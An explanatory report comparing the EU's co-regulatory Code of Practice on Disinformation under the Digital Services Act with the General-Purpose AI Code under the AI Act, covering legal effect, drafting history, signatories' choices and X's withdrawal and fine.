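# Co-regulatory codes of practice drafted with the firms that sign them: the EU codes on disinformation and general-purpose AI

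## What is a co-regulatory code, and what does signing one change?

A co-regulatory code of practice is a set of voluntary commitments that companies help to write and that a public authority then uses when judging whether those companies obey a law. The European Union has two prominent ones. The Code of Practice on Disinformation (the disinformation code) began in 2018, was rewritten in 2022 and covers online platforms, search engines and the advertising industry. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the AI code) appeared in July 2025. It covers model providers, the companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. These models can do many different tasks and are the technology behind chatbots. A company that formally accepts a code, or some of its commitments, becomes a signatory.

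Signing is voluntary, but each code is linked to a law that binds the companies it covers whether or not they sign. The disinformation code is linked to the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, which regulates online platforms, and the AI code to the AI Act of 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the DSA's rules for the largest platforms and, through its AI Office, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

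### Self-regulation, co-regulation and direct regulation

Under co-regulation, a law sets a duty in general terms, a code written with the regulated firms spells out how to meet it, and an authority checks the result. Firms that self-regulate write their own rules and answer for them only to one another, their customers and the press. Under direct regulation, lawmakers or an authority write the specific rules and punish whoever breaks them.

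The EU first relied on self-regulation to reduce the risk that disinformation spreads on platforms. According to the European Commission's history of the code, industry players agreed on "self-regulatory standards" in 2018. A platform that ignored its promise broke no law on disinformation risk, because the DSA did not yet exist. Since 1 July 2025, the EU has relied on co-regulation instead. The DSA obliges the largest platforms to reduce certain risks, and the code lists ways to do so. *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* (Hermanns, 2025) describes the change as a move from a self-regulatory to a co-regulatory instrument.

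Under direct regulation, lawmakers write the detailed requirements themselves instead of leaving them to a code. They might, for instance, order every platform to label a post within 24 hours once two accredited fact-checkers had rated it false, and set a fine for each post it missed. That example is invented, but the DSA does regulate some related matters this way. Its Article 39 requires the largest platforms to publish a searchable archive of the advertisements they carry. The article lists what each entry must contain, including who paid, and requires platforms to keep the entry up until a year after the advertisement last ran.

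These categories are less distinct in practice. Interface's *Soft Law, Hard Risks* (2025), a policy brief on co-regulation under the DSA, treats the codes as formally voluntary but able to have "de facto legal consequences", and finds it unclear where voluntary cooperation stops and enforceable obligation starts.

### Why let firms help, and why not

The usual argument for letting firms help draft codes is that they understand their own systems better than officials do. A platform's engineers know what those systems can detect and what a given change would break. Officials mostly don't, so they may write rules that are impossible to follow or easy to dodge. Codes should also be quicker to revise than statutes, which helps when technology changes during lawmaking. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, a year before general-purpose models became popular. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice,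 a long journey not over yet* describes how lawmakers then added provisions on these models at a late stage and left much of the content to guidance and codes. Codes can be slow too, though, as the disinformation code took four years to get from its first version to its second, and the AI code came out more than two months after its statutory deadline. Finally, firms that helped write a commitment probably comply more willingly, since they have less reason to fight it and already have staff who understand it.

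The usual objection to co-regulatory codes is regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they are supposed to restrain. Even without corruption, the knowledge that earns firms a place in the drafting lets them overstate how hard a measure would be, and officials who lack that knowledge cannot easily check. Large companies can assign people to read every draft, while a small charity may have nobody free in time; MediaLaws makes this complaint about the AI code's timetable. Because a voluntary code needs signatures, a firm can also bargain by threatening not to sign. Capture may do even more damage under co-regulation than under self-regulation, because once an authority has accepted a weak promise, a company can cite it as evidence that it obeys the law.

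How much weight that evidence carries depends on the statute, and the DSA and the AI Act give a signature quite different effects.

### Signing under the Digital Services Act

The DSA's heaviest duties fall on very large platforms, meaning online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated as such. Under Article 34 of the law, in the text that the Council of the European Union (2022) published, each of them must assess the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The law sorts the risks into four groups:

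- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

Disinformation does not appear on the list by name. Hermanns places it under civic discourse and elections, with support from recital 104 (recitals are the numbered explanations that open an EU law).

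Once a platform has identified its risks, Article 35 requires it to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. The article lists eleven kinds of measure that a platform may use, such as redesigning a feature, testing its algorithms or changing how it sells advertising, but the list is not exhaustive. One of the eleven is cooperating with other platforms through a code of conduct, so a platform could in principle satisfy Article 35 without joining a code.

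Under Article 45, when a significant systemic risk affects several very large platforms, the Commission may invite them to help draw up a code, with commitments to take measures that reduce the risk and to report on those measures and their outcomes (Inside Global Tech, 2025). The signatories of the disinformation code had already written it. In October 2024 they asked the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, to assess the existing text under Article 45. Both endorsed it on 13 February 2025.

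Signing a code has practical effect through Article 37 of the DSA, which requires every very large platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must check whether the platform complies with the DSA's own duties and with any commitments it undertook in an Article 45 code. The auditing firm may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the twelve months before the audit, and it must promise to sell none in the twelve months after. Its fee may not depend on the result. The audit opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Any opinion other than "positive" comes with recommendations, and the platform then has a month to adopt a report on what it will do about them. It may decline a recommendation, but it must give its reasons and describe any alternative steps it took. Within three months of receiving the audit,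 it must publish both the audit report and its own report, though it may remove confidential material from the public versions.

A very large platform that signs takes on extra commitments and a yearly audit of them. In return, it can cite the code as one of its Article 35 measures, but neither Article 35 nor Article 37 guarantees that the code will be enough. Neither article attaches a fine to breaking a commitment as such, and Hermanns notes that any signatory may withdraw. Signatories also choose which commitments to accept, and a cautious company lawyer could reasonably advise accepting fewer.

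### Signing under the AI Act

The AI Act offers more for a signature. It starts from two sets of duties, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces as they now stand. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it was trained and tested, ready for the AI Office;
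- give information to companies that want to build the model into their own products;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. In the AI Act, "systemic risk" refers to large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (trying to make the model misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity against theft and attack.

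Article 55's broad phrases do not settle how many tests a company must run or what counts as an adequate defence, and the AI code exists to fill in that kind of detail. Under Article 56, the AI Office "may invite" all providers of general-purpose models, along with national authorities, to take part in drawing up the code. Civil society organisations, academics, independent experts and others "may support the process". That wording gives model providers a more central role than their critics, but it does not specify who writes the code. The AI Office gave that job to 13 outside experts.

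Under the 2024 version of the Act, the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, had to assess whether the finished code was adequate. Since July 2026 this has been the Commission's job, and it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The assessment mainly concerns whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and less what results it achieves. Article 56 also calls for performance indicators "as appropriate", but MediaLaws reports that the AI code had none when the Commission assessed it. The Commission accepted this for the time being and encouraged participants to develop some later. It published its favourable opinion on 1 August 2025, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* records.

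Article 56 also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if a code could not be finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. These rules would take the form of an implementing act, a binding decision that applies across the EU. Providers who disliked a draft therefore had to weigh it against rules that officials might write without them.

As passed in 2024, Article 56 also let the Commission approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" within the Union, though the article did not explain what that would mean for a provider that had never signed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted this power with effect from 27 July 2026, but many summaries still mention it. Articles 53 and 55 also still refer to an "approved" code of practice. In recital 41 of the amending law,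 the legislators explained that providers should be able to rely on a code that has passed the adequacy assessment.

Fines come under Article 101. The Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (The two figures meet at a turnover of €500 million, so for any company larger than that the percentage sets the ceiling.) The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and the possible grounds are these:

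- it infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- it ignored a request for information or gave a false or incomplete answer;
- it failed to carry out a measure that the Commission had requested;
- it refused the Commission access to a model for evaluation.

A signatory that drops a commitment in the AI code risks a fine only if its conduct also amounts to one of the failures listed in Article 101 of the AI Act. When the Commission sets the amount of a fine, the article requires it to take commitments in codes of practice into account. It does not specify whether they should lower the fine because the company made an effort or raise it because the company broke its word.

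### What a signatory of the AI code gains

A model provider can show that it meets its duties by relying on the code, by complying with a European harmonised standard once one exists, or by demonstrating "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the European Commission to assess. The main benefit of signing is that a provider does not have to design its own method and persuade the Commission that it is adequate. The Commission describes the advantage as "reduced administrative burden and increased legal certainty" compared with providers who prove compliance in other ways.

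A second gain comes from enforcement policy, not the articles themselves. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code, the Commission will focus its enforcement towards signatories on monitoring whether they adhere to the code, and signatories benefit from "increased trust". This may matter a great deal to a company, but the Commission could change this policy without amending the law. Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which gives them a regular forum for discussing how to apply the code.

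A provider that opts out of one of the code's three chapters (Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security) loses these benefits for the duties that chapter covers. Signing the Copyright chapter shows only that a provider has the kind of policy Article 53 requires, not that it complies with copyright law in general. Providers may rely on the code only until a harmonised standard replaces it.

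### Does following the AI code create a presumption of compliance?

Summaries of the AI code disagree about how adherence affects a company's legal position. MediaLaws states that adherence has "the legal effect of granting to the signatories a presumption of compliance" with the Act. CADE calls the code non-binding and expects it to help providers demonstrate compliance. The difference matters because a presumption shifts the burden of proof. The authority must then treat the company as compliant until someone shows otherwise. Without a presumption, adherence is only evidence of compliance, which the authority may find insufficient.

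Under the text of the Act, following a code does not give providers a presumption of conformity. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) say that providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance. The next sentence in each paragraph grants a "presumption of conformity" to those who comply with European harmonised standards, so far as the standards cover the duty in question. Lawmakers presumably meant different things by the two phrases, since they put them side by side. Recital 117 of the original Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 117* reproduces, also describes providers relying on codes "to demonstrate compliance". In July 2026 the legislators made this explicit, writing in recital 41 of the amending law that the codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital does not bind in the way an article does, but this one agrees with the articles.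 MediaLaws itself adds, later in the same piece, that the code neither rules out enforcement action nor binds the Commission in how it interprets the Act, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption.

Even if a signatory runs every evaluation in the Safety and Security chapter, the Commission can still conclude that it breached Article 55, for example by overlooking a serious danger in its model. Following the code is good evidence of compliance, but it does not lead the Commission to presume that the company complied, as following a harmonised standard on the point would.

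The code creates no presumption of compliance, but keeping its commitments probably gives a company some protection in practice. The body that would bring a case has already declared the code adequate, and a company that had kept every commitment could fairly ask what else it should have done. The weaker the commitments, the more this argument helps the company, so the drafting still matters.

### Timeline of the two codes

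- **2018:** Industry players agree on the first disinformation code.
- **May 2021:** The Commission publishes guidance on the code's shortcomings.
- **16 June 2022:** Thirty-four signatories present the rewritten disinformation code.
- **19 October 2022:** The EU adopts the DSA.
- **July 2024:** The AI Office launches the drafting of the AI code.
- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force.
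- **13 February 2025:** The Commission and the Board for Digital Services endorse the disinformation code as a code of conduct under the DSA.
- **1 July 2025:** That change takes effect, and the text becomes the Code of Conduct on Disinformation.
- **10 July 2025:** The Commission publishes the final AI code.
- **1 August 2025:** The Commission issues its opinion that the AI code is adequate.
- **2 August 2025:** Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act begin to apply.
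- **27 July 2026:** The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force and removes the power to give a code general validity.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission gains the power to fine model providers under Article 101. The business federation FEDIL gives the same date for the AI Office's full enforcement and investigation powers.
- **2 August 2027:** Deadline for providers to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act.

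## How did platforms help write the disinformation code?

Platforms and advertising bodies wrote the 2018 disinformation code, while a separate board of journalists, broadcasters, campaigners, fact-checkers and academics could only comment on it. Fact-checkers and campaign groups wrote the 2022 version with the platforms. It is far more detailed, but each platform still decides which commitments to accept.

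### The Commission's call and the two groups

The idea of a code came from an expert group on fake news that the Commission set up in January 2018. The group had 39 members, including seven academics, seven journalists and six people from large technology companies, according to Oleart and Bouza García's *From self to co-regulation in the EU's approach to disinformation*. It favoured mostly non-regulatory responses. Monique Goyens, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, voted against the group's report because the report ignored how platforms earn money from advertisements in false stories.

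On 26 April 2018 the Commission took up the idea and announced a forum that would write a code by July. It wanted the code to bring a "measurable reduction of online disinformation" (European Commission, *Meeting of the Multistakeholder Forum on Disinformation*, 2018). The Next Web (2018) reported that the forum first met on 29 May, in private and without a public announcement.

In the forum, a Working Group of platforms, advertisers and the advertising industry would draft the code, and a Sounding Board of media bodies, civil society organisations, fact-checkers and academics would advise. The European Federation of Journalists' *First meeting of the EU Multistakeholder Forum on Disinformation* (2018) lists Google, Facebook, Twitter, Mozilla and Wikimedia in the Working Group, and the federation, BEUC and the European Broadcasting Union on the Sounding Board.

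According to IAB Europe, an online advertising association that belonged to the Working Group, the Commission's digital policy department had designated the group, so the platforms did not simply take the job of drafting for themselves. Self-regulation also did not require the Commission to leave the critics out, since the EU definition that the Sounding Board later quoted includes non-governmental organisations among those who may write self-regulatory guidelines.

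The Working Group delivered a draft on 17 July. In a statement included in the European Commission's *A draft code of practice on online disinformation* (2018), the Sounding Board asked for concrete commitments, clarity about who was committing to what, measurable performance indicators and a means of redress for breaches. The Commission wasn't satisfied either. One of its officials, quoted anonymously in Agence Europe's *Code of good practices on disinformation expected for 26 September* (2018), recalled telling the drafters that the July text was "not sufficient".

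### What the Sounding Board won and lost

After taking advice from outside lawyers, the Working Group circulated a new draft in late August and another on 13 September. By then it had added references to fact-checkers and to disclosing who paid for political advertisements and how much. The minutes of the forum's last drafting meeting, the European Commission's *Fourth meeting of the Multistakeholder Forum on Disinformation* (2018), show that the Commission pressed for further changes, suggesting, for instance, indicators of whether the code worked as well as whether firms had carried it out.

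At that meeting on 17 September, the Sounding Board's spokesperson, Ravi Kiran Vatrapu of Copenhagen Business School, said the board could not support the text. Some members saw no point in continuing unless the Working Group promised a much better draft very quickly. The representatives of the European Broadcasting Union, the Association of Commercial Television, the Association of European Radios and the European Federation of Journalists then walked out.

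Those who stayed discussed changes that the Sounding Board wanted. The text of the *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* shows what became of them:

- The code protects anonymous and pseudonymous accounts, as the board had asked.
- It makes expulsion a last resort, also at the board's request.
- It does not require platforms to publish the targeting criteria for political advertisements.
- It does not ask firms to report how many staff or how much money they devote to disinformation.
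- The board wanted the advertising commitment to cover every site that spreads disinformation. The final wording still centres on sites and accounts that misrepresent who they are.

The Working Group accepted requests that would have required little of the platforms and refused those that would have made them disclose more or turn away more advertising business. Comparing the minutes with the final text can't show why it refused them, but the pattern is what one would expect when firms write the commitments they must keep.

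On 24 September 2018, the board adopted *The Sounding Board's Unanimous Final Opinion on the So-Called Code of Practice*. The opinion concluded that the text was "by no means self-regulation" and that the platforms had therefore not delivered a code of practice. Its main objections correspond to particular clauses.

| Sounding Board's objection | Wording of the 2018 code |
| --- | --- |
| No common approach | The code "allows for different approaches to accomplishing the spirit of the provisions" |
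| No clear and meaningful commitments | Platforms would use "reasonable efforts towards devising approaches" to disclose advertising on political issues (commitment 4) |
| No measurable objectives or indicators | Six items come under the heading "Key Performance Indicators", but none contains a number to reach. The main one is a yearly report that "may include" certain topics |
| No compliance or enforcement tool | Signatories may "invite" a firm that won't respect its commitments to withdraw |

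Most of this criticism is sound. The board overstated its case when it wrote that there was "no possibility to monitor" the process, since signatories promised public yearly reports, a review of those reports by an outside organisation and a joint evaluation after 12 months. But the signatories would choose the reviewer, which would have no target to measure them against. Some commitments also referred to an annex of good practice, *Annex II Current Best Practices from Signatories of the Code of Practice*, which listed policies that companies already had, such as Facebook's policy on false news. A firm could apparently meet those commitments by keeping its existing policies.

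The Working Group defended the code as a first step. In a statement carried by AIM, a trade association, its spokesperson, Siada El Ramly of the platforms' own association EDIMA, pointed out that the Commission's expert group had recommended starting without regulation. Free speech was also an argument for caution. The code provides that governments should not compel signatories to delete lawful content solely because someone thinks it "false", and some Sounding Board members had themselves asked who would decide what counted as disinformation. This is a decent reason to avoid strict rules on removing posts, but it doesn't explain why platforms could not report their staffing or publish how political advertisers chose their audiences.

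The Commission published the code on 26 September with the board's opinion. Agence Europe's *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation adopted by multiparty forum despite divisions* described the final version as very similar to the July draft. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and advertising bodies signed in October, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later.

### The Commission's 2021 guidance

By May 2021 the Commission had accepted much of the Sounding Board's criticism. In its guidance on strengthening the code, the European Commission (2021) still called the 2018 text a "first-of-its-kind achievement" but listed serious shortcomings, including the lack of proper monitoring and performance indicators. Some of the evidence came from platforms' monthly reports to the Commission on COVID-19 disinformation, which often didn't show whether a measure applied in every member state or every EU language.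 Without a common template, officials also struggled to compare one platform with another.

The guidance called for stronger and more specific commitments in every area, and for the code to address both deliberate deception and harmful false information that people share in good faith. It also called for new signatories, including smaller platforms, messaging services, advertisers, payment services and fact-checkers, and for a permanent body to keep the text up to date.

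It also tried to limit selective signing. Signatories "should not, in principle" refuse commitments relevant to their services, and should publicly justify any refusal.

None of this was binding on the platforms. But the Commission had by then proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA), and it told very large platforms that joining a stronger code would help them prepare for the act.

### Who wrote the 2022 version

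The existing signatories and some prospective ones met as an "Assembly" on 8 July 2021. According to the European Commission's *2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2022), they approved rules for the drafting and invited organisations interested in becoming signatories to take part. A critic who wanted to help write the code therefore had to consider signing it. The European Commission's *Revision of the Code of Practice* (2021) reports that 26 prospective signatories had joined the drafting by December. The Commission expected a text by the end of March 2022 and received it on 16 June.

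The European Commission's *Questions and Answers* lists the 34 organisations that signed at the launch. Eleven ran platforms, web portals or search engines, and a twelfth, DOT Europe (formerly EDIMA), was the platforms' trade association. Seven came from advertising, and another seven, including NewsGuard and Adobe, offered technical tools or specialist knowledge. The other eight were four fact-checking organisations (Maldita, PagellaPolitica, Demagog and Faktograf) and four civil society or research groups, including Avaaz and Reporters Without Borders. The list did not include BEUC or any of the four media bodies that had walked out in 2018.

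The signatories hired two outsiders to help the drafters reach agreement, so the outsiders' clients included the firms whose promises were under negotiation. The consultancy Valdani, Vicari and Associates (VVA) facilitated the process, and Oreste Pollicino, a professor of constitutional law at Bocconi University, acted as "honest broker". The European Commission describes their role as facilitation and mentions no power to impose wording or overrule a signatory. According to the Commission and the code's preamble, the signatories wrote the text. VVA and Pollicino therefore seem to have been mediators, without the drafting role that the independent experts later had on the AI code.

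How far the platforms dominated this larger group is disputed. Oleart and Bouza García call them the main drafters of the code and argue that they shaped it to suit themselves. Their study draws on 167 consultation documents, 45 interviews and records of meetings with the Commission. It provides good evidence that large platforms had frequent access to officials and that policymakers treated them as indispensable partners. Its evidence about the code's wording is weaker, because it does not trace clauses through the drafts. Other organisations also wanted co-regulation. Of the 25 in the study that discussed it, only two opposed it, and several publishers and other critics had proposed it in 2018 as a way to put more pressure on platforms.

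Chystoforova and Reviglio (2025), in *Framing the role of experts in platform governance*, give a plausible explanation of how platforms could prevail without outnumbering everyone else. They interviewed academics, industry representatives and civil society experts involved with the code, including former members of the Sounding Board. Experts mostly worked unpaid, whereas a platform could assign a whole team to the code. Interviewees with experience of other fields felt the imbalance more strongly here than in areas such as agricultural policy. The study did not include the platforms' own representatives, so it describes the process only as others involved saw it.

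The companies defend their role in drafting by pointing to their expertise. A Microsoft representative told Oleart and Bouza García that the code was "much more detailed than regulation", and that drafting it in such detail required companies that knew which measurements were technically possible. This is hard to deny for questions such as whether a platform can count the people who saw a fact-check in Estonia. The argument is weaker for questions such as how much a platform should pay fact-checkers, where the company's special knowledge is mainly of its own spending preferences.

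### The 2018 and 2022 texts compared

The new code was much longer than the 2018 text, which has 21 numbered commitments, 15 on what signatories would do and six on reporting and review. The European Commission counts 44 commitments in *The Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation 2022* (2022), along with 128 measures, which are specific actions that carry out the commitments.

| | 2018 | 2022 |
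| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular reports | Yearly | Every six months for very large platforms, yearly for others |
| Detail of reports | Each firm largely decides what to include | A common template, with data for each service and member state |
| Indicators | No numerical measures | Numerical indicators attached to many measures, plus indicators of the code's overall effect |
| Outside check | A reviewer that the signatories select | Independent audits of very large platforms, at their own expense |
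| Declining a commitment | No explanation required | The firm must explain why the commitment isn't relevant |
| Changing the text | All signatories must agree | A permanent task-force decides by consensus |

The 2022 code has three kinds of reporting. "Qualitative reporting elements" are written answers, such as a description of a platform's agreements with fact-checkers. "Service level indicators" are figures, such as the number of those agreements in each language. "Structural indicators" are meant to show whether disinformation is becoming less common, on each platform and across the EU. The drafters had not worked out the structural indicators when they signed the code, and promised to publish a first set within nine months.

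These indicators only partly address the Sounding Board's complaint about measurable objectives. A platform can report how many posts it labelled, but that number doesn't show whether it labelled enough. Studies of the code's results and the Commission's own monitoring both depend on what platforms report, so the common template is one of the more useful changes.

### How free each signatory is to choose

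In 2018 the drafters wrote a preamble that let each company sign up only to the commitments that matched its products, market role, technical capabilities and legal liability. The company listed the commitments it chose on a form. It could later withdraw from any of them "at any time" by notifying the Commission and the other signatories, without giving a reason.

The 2022 preamble is stricter. Signatories agree to accept the commitments and measures relevant to their services. A firm that leaves one out as "not relevant or pertinent" must explain why in its subscription document, which lists what it has accepted. Smaller services may propose lighter versions of the measures or a plan to introduce them gradually.

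The code appoints nobody to decide which commitments are relevant to a signatory. The task-force can discuss a company's choices, but the preamble gives it no power to reject an explanation. The European Commission states that it is "for the signatories to decide which commitments they sign up to". A search engine that hosts no user posts has an obvious reason to skip a measure about them, but a social network that declines to work with fact-checkers, for which it has much less reason, can also sign the rest of the code. A signatory can leave altogether just by notifying the task-force, and some platforms later left or dropped commitments.

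### Fact-checking from 2018 to 2022

The fact-checking commitments show how much the rewriting added and what its limits were. The 2018 code had no chapter on fact-checking. Under commitment 1, platforms would cut off advertising income for certain deceptive behaviour, and their policies "could potentially take place in partnership with fact-checking organizations". Under commitment 12, they would support independent efforts to track disinformation, including a planned network of fact-checkers. That support meant sharing data, doing joint research or forming other partnerships "if relevant and possible". Commitment 15 added a yearly event for academics, fact-checkers and industry. The code did not require platforms to pay fact-checkers or to show users their findings.

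The 2022 code has four commitments and 12 measures on fact-checking. Platforms that accept the relevant ones promise to:

- make agreements with independent fact-checkers that cover every member state;
- pay them "fair financial contributions";
- use their work consistently across their services, in every EU language;
- help fund a shared collection of fact-checks, which representatives of the fact-checkers would govern;
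- give fact-checkers information about what happened to the content they checked.

Fact-checkers that sign have obligations too. They must meet strict standards of ethics and transparency and protect their independence.

In 2018, a video platform with users in Slovenia but no Slovenian fact-checking partner could have met commitment 12 by sharing a dataset with a university in another country. A platform that accepted commitments 30 and 31 in 2022 would need a fact-checking agreement covering Slovenia and would have to pay for the work, use it in Slovenian, and report figures for the country.

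The platform would still have plenty of discretion. It could "integrate, showcase, or otherwise consistently use" fact-checks, which might mean a label on a false video or an information panel near it. The chapter does not specify how many videos fact-checkers should review or how quickly a label should appear. It also does not define a "fair" payment, although fact-checkers can report whether they consider their pay fair. A footnote allows some details of the agreements to stay confidential for commercial reasons.

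### What the new drafters changed

The fact-checkers who helped write the 2022 code probably deserve some of the credit for its new chapter. The code included a promise to pay them, which was missing from the 2018 version, when they could only advise. They were also negotiating over their own income, and Oleart and Bouza García note that platforms often fund fact-checking organisations at least in part. An organisation funded this way has good reason to ask for a contract, and perhaps less reason to press for changes to how the platform works.

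The effect of changing the drafters is also hard to measure separately because the change coincided with the Commission's guidance and the proposal for the DSA. For instance, the shared collection of fact-checks addresses the Commission's 2021 finding that false content kept reappearing on other platforms because no central collection existed. Platforms might have accepted the collection even if only companies had drafted the code, given the Commission's requests and the pending DSA.

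The negotiation largely left out the business model that Goyens had objected to in 2018. The European Commission points out that the code added promises to keep advertising away from disinformation and to make recommender systems, which choose what users see, show unreliable sources less prominently. But Chystoforova and Reviglio argue that the code treats symptoms and not the underlying cause, which they see as algorithms built to maximise engagement.

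Platforms also kept a say in how others would measure them. The Commission chairs the task-force, which brings together the signatories, media regulators and the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of researchers and fact-checkers. The task-force agrees the reporting templates, refines the indicators and updates the commitments. It decides by consensus, so a platform can block a stricter template, just as a fact-checker can block a weaker one, and the existing version stays in place until everyone agrees. Platforms also have leverage through funding. They paid for the pilot test of the structural indicators, and Chystoforova and Reviglio report that the platforms hesitated over paying TrustLab, the company running the test, and postponed the payment.

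## What happens when a platform leaves the disinformation code or drops commitments?

A platform can leave the disinformation code, as Twitter did in May 2023, or stay and drop some commitments, as Google, Microsoft, TikTok and Meta did in January 2025. Neither step in itself breaks the Digital Services Act (DSA). The platform must still reduce the risks from disinformation, but it can no longer cite the dropped commitments as evidence that it does so. There is no public sign that the Commission has penalised a platform for either step.

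### Twitter's exit in May 2023

Twitter signed the 2022 code a few months before Elon Musk bought the company. Its promises included one to "defund the dissemination of disinformation", according to Brookings' *Twitter, the EU, and self-regulation of disinformation*. In early 2023, under Musk, Twitter was the only major platform that failed to send the Commission a complete report, according to the Social Science Research Council's news item *Twitter Withdraws From EU Disinformation Code, Commissioner Says*. The report it sent contained little data and no commitment to empower fact-checkers.

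The public learned of Twitter's exit from a tweet in late May by Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market. "You can run but you can't hide," he wrote, adding that the company's obligations remained. Twitter gave the press no explanation, only its usual automated reply (B360 Nepal's *EU official says Twitter abandons bloc's voluntary pact against disinformation*).

On 5 June Věra Jourová, a Commission vice-president, met the remaining signatories. She told journalists that Twitter had made a mistake and "chose confrontation" (Malay Mail, 2023). She accepted that the code was voluntary, but said that Twitter had "attracted a lot of attention" by leaving and that the Commission would examine its compliance with EU law "vigorously and urgently" (Agence Europe, *Věra Jourová believes Twitter made a mistake by leaving EU Code*). That September she said Musk was not "off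 the hook", because the company, by then renamed X, still had to obey "the hard law" (DW).

Critics of the EU see remarks like these as proof that the code was never voluntary. The fullest version of their case is *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a staff report by the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee. It includes internal Google emails, obtained by subpoena, from 22 June 2023, less than four weeks after news of Twitter's exit. In them, employees wrote that the company didn't really have a choice about taking part, and that the Commission largely set the agenda of the code's working groups. The report is openly partisan and treats the code as censorship throughout, but the emails are decent evidence that a large signatory felt pressure to stay. They don't show what would have happened if Google had left, and X's experience is a better guide to that.

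### What followed for X in law

The Commission had designated Twitter as a very large platform on 25 April 2023, a month before the exit became public, and the DSA's duties applied to it from 28 August. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) records that X had not delivered its first risk assessment by that date, so on 5 September the Commission sent it questions about risks to civic discourse and elections. X submitted the assessment nine days later. In October the Commission demanded information about X's compliance with ten articles of the DSA, and on 18 December it opened formal proceedings. According to European Interest's *Digital Services Act*, these also covered ineffective measures against the manipulation of information.

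On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. Each of the three breaches it found has some counterpart in the code.

| What the Commission found | DSA article | Closest part of the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X sold "verified" checkmarks without meaningful identity checks, which misled users | 25(1) | The chapter on manipulative behaviour, which covers impersonation and fake accounts |
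| X's archive of advertisements lacked key details and was hard to search | 39 | Commitment 10, on archives of political advertisements |
| X did not give researchers effective access to public data | 40(12) | The chapter on supporting researchers |

The fine therefore concerns some of the same subjects as the code, but it is based on duties X would also have had as a signatory. Under the code's preamble, the DSA prevails wherever the two overlap and, in particular, Commitment 10 does not replace Article 39.

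TikTok stayed in the code but also faced a case over its advertising archive. The Commission closed that case on the day it fined X, by accepting TikTok's binding promises to fix the archive (Pingen (2026), *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*). The Commission may have treated TikTok more gently because it was a signatory, but TikTok's offer to fix the archive is a simpler explanation. X later proposed corrections too, and the EU accepted them on 15 July 2026 (Boursorama (2026), *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*). Musk is also trying to have the fine overturned, with the US government's support (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

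The fine did not settle whether X properly assessed and reduced its systemic risks under Articles 34 and 35, which is the question closest to disinformation. In January 2026 the Commission widened its 2023 investigation of X's recommender systems and opened another into Grok, the AI tool built into X (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). If leaving the code ever counts against X, it will probably be in a case of this kind.

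### Recital 104 and unexplained refusal

Under Recital 104 of the DSA, if a platform declines the Commission's invitation to take part in a code and does not properly explain why, the Commission may take the refusal into account, where relevant, in deciding whether the platform has broken the law. Under the same recital, joining a code does not prove that a platform complies.

Under the recital, a platform's refusal to take part in the code is only evidence that may help to establish some other breach, such as inadequate risk reduction under Article 35, which does not make the code the minimum standard. Some descriptions make the recital sound stronger. Democracy Reporting International, which has signed the code, writes in *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* that an unjustified refusal can count as a potential violation, and that a platform outside the code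 must show that its own measures work at least as well. Stephan Mündges of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network told Jahangir (2025), in *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation*, that such platforms must show "equivalent measures".

In practice, officials may apply the stricter test. The House Judiciary Committee quotes Meta's notes of a March 2024 meeting about the Commission's election guidelines, which are also formally voluntary. According to the notes, Prabhat Agarwal, who led the Commission's DSA enforcement unit, said that platforms departing from the guidelines would need alternatives that were "equal or better". If the Commission treats the code the same way, Mündges and Democracy Reporting International have described its policy correctly, even though the recital does not go that far.

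There is no public sign that the Commission has used recital 104 against anyone. The three breaches in the X decision don't depend on whether X belonged to a code. Twitter's exit would also be a difficult first case. The company gave no public reason for leaving, which seems to fit the recital, but it left before the DSA's duties applied to it and two years before the code became a code of conduct under that law. The Commission would have a stronger case if it invited X back now and X refused without explanation.

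A partial exit fits the recital even less well. Google, for example, dropped the fact-checking chapter but still takes part in the code and has filed an explanation. The Commission could argue that the explanation isn't a proper one, but only within a case about Google's risks.

### The conversion into a DSA code of conduct

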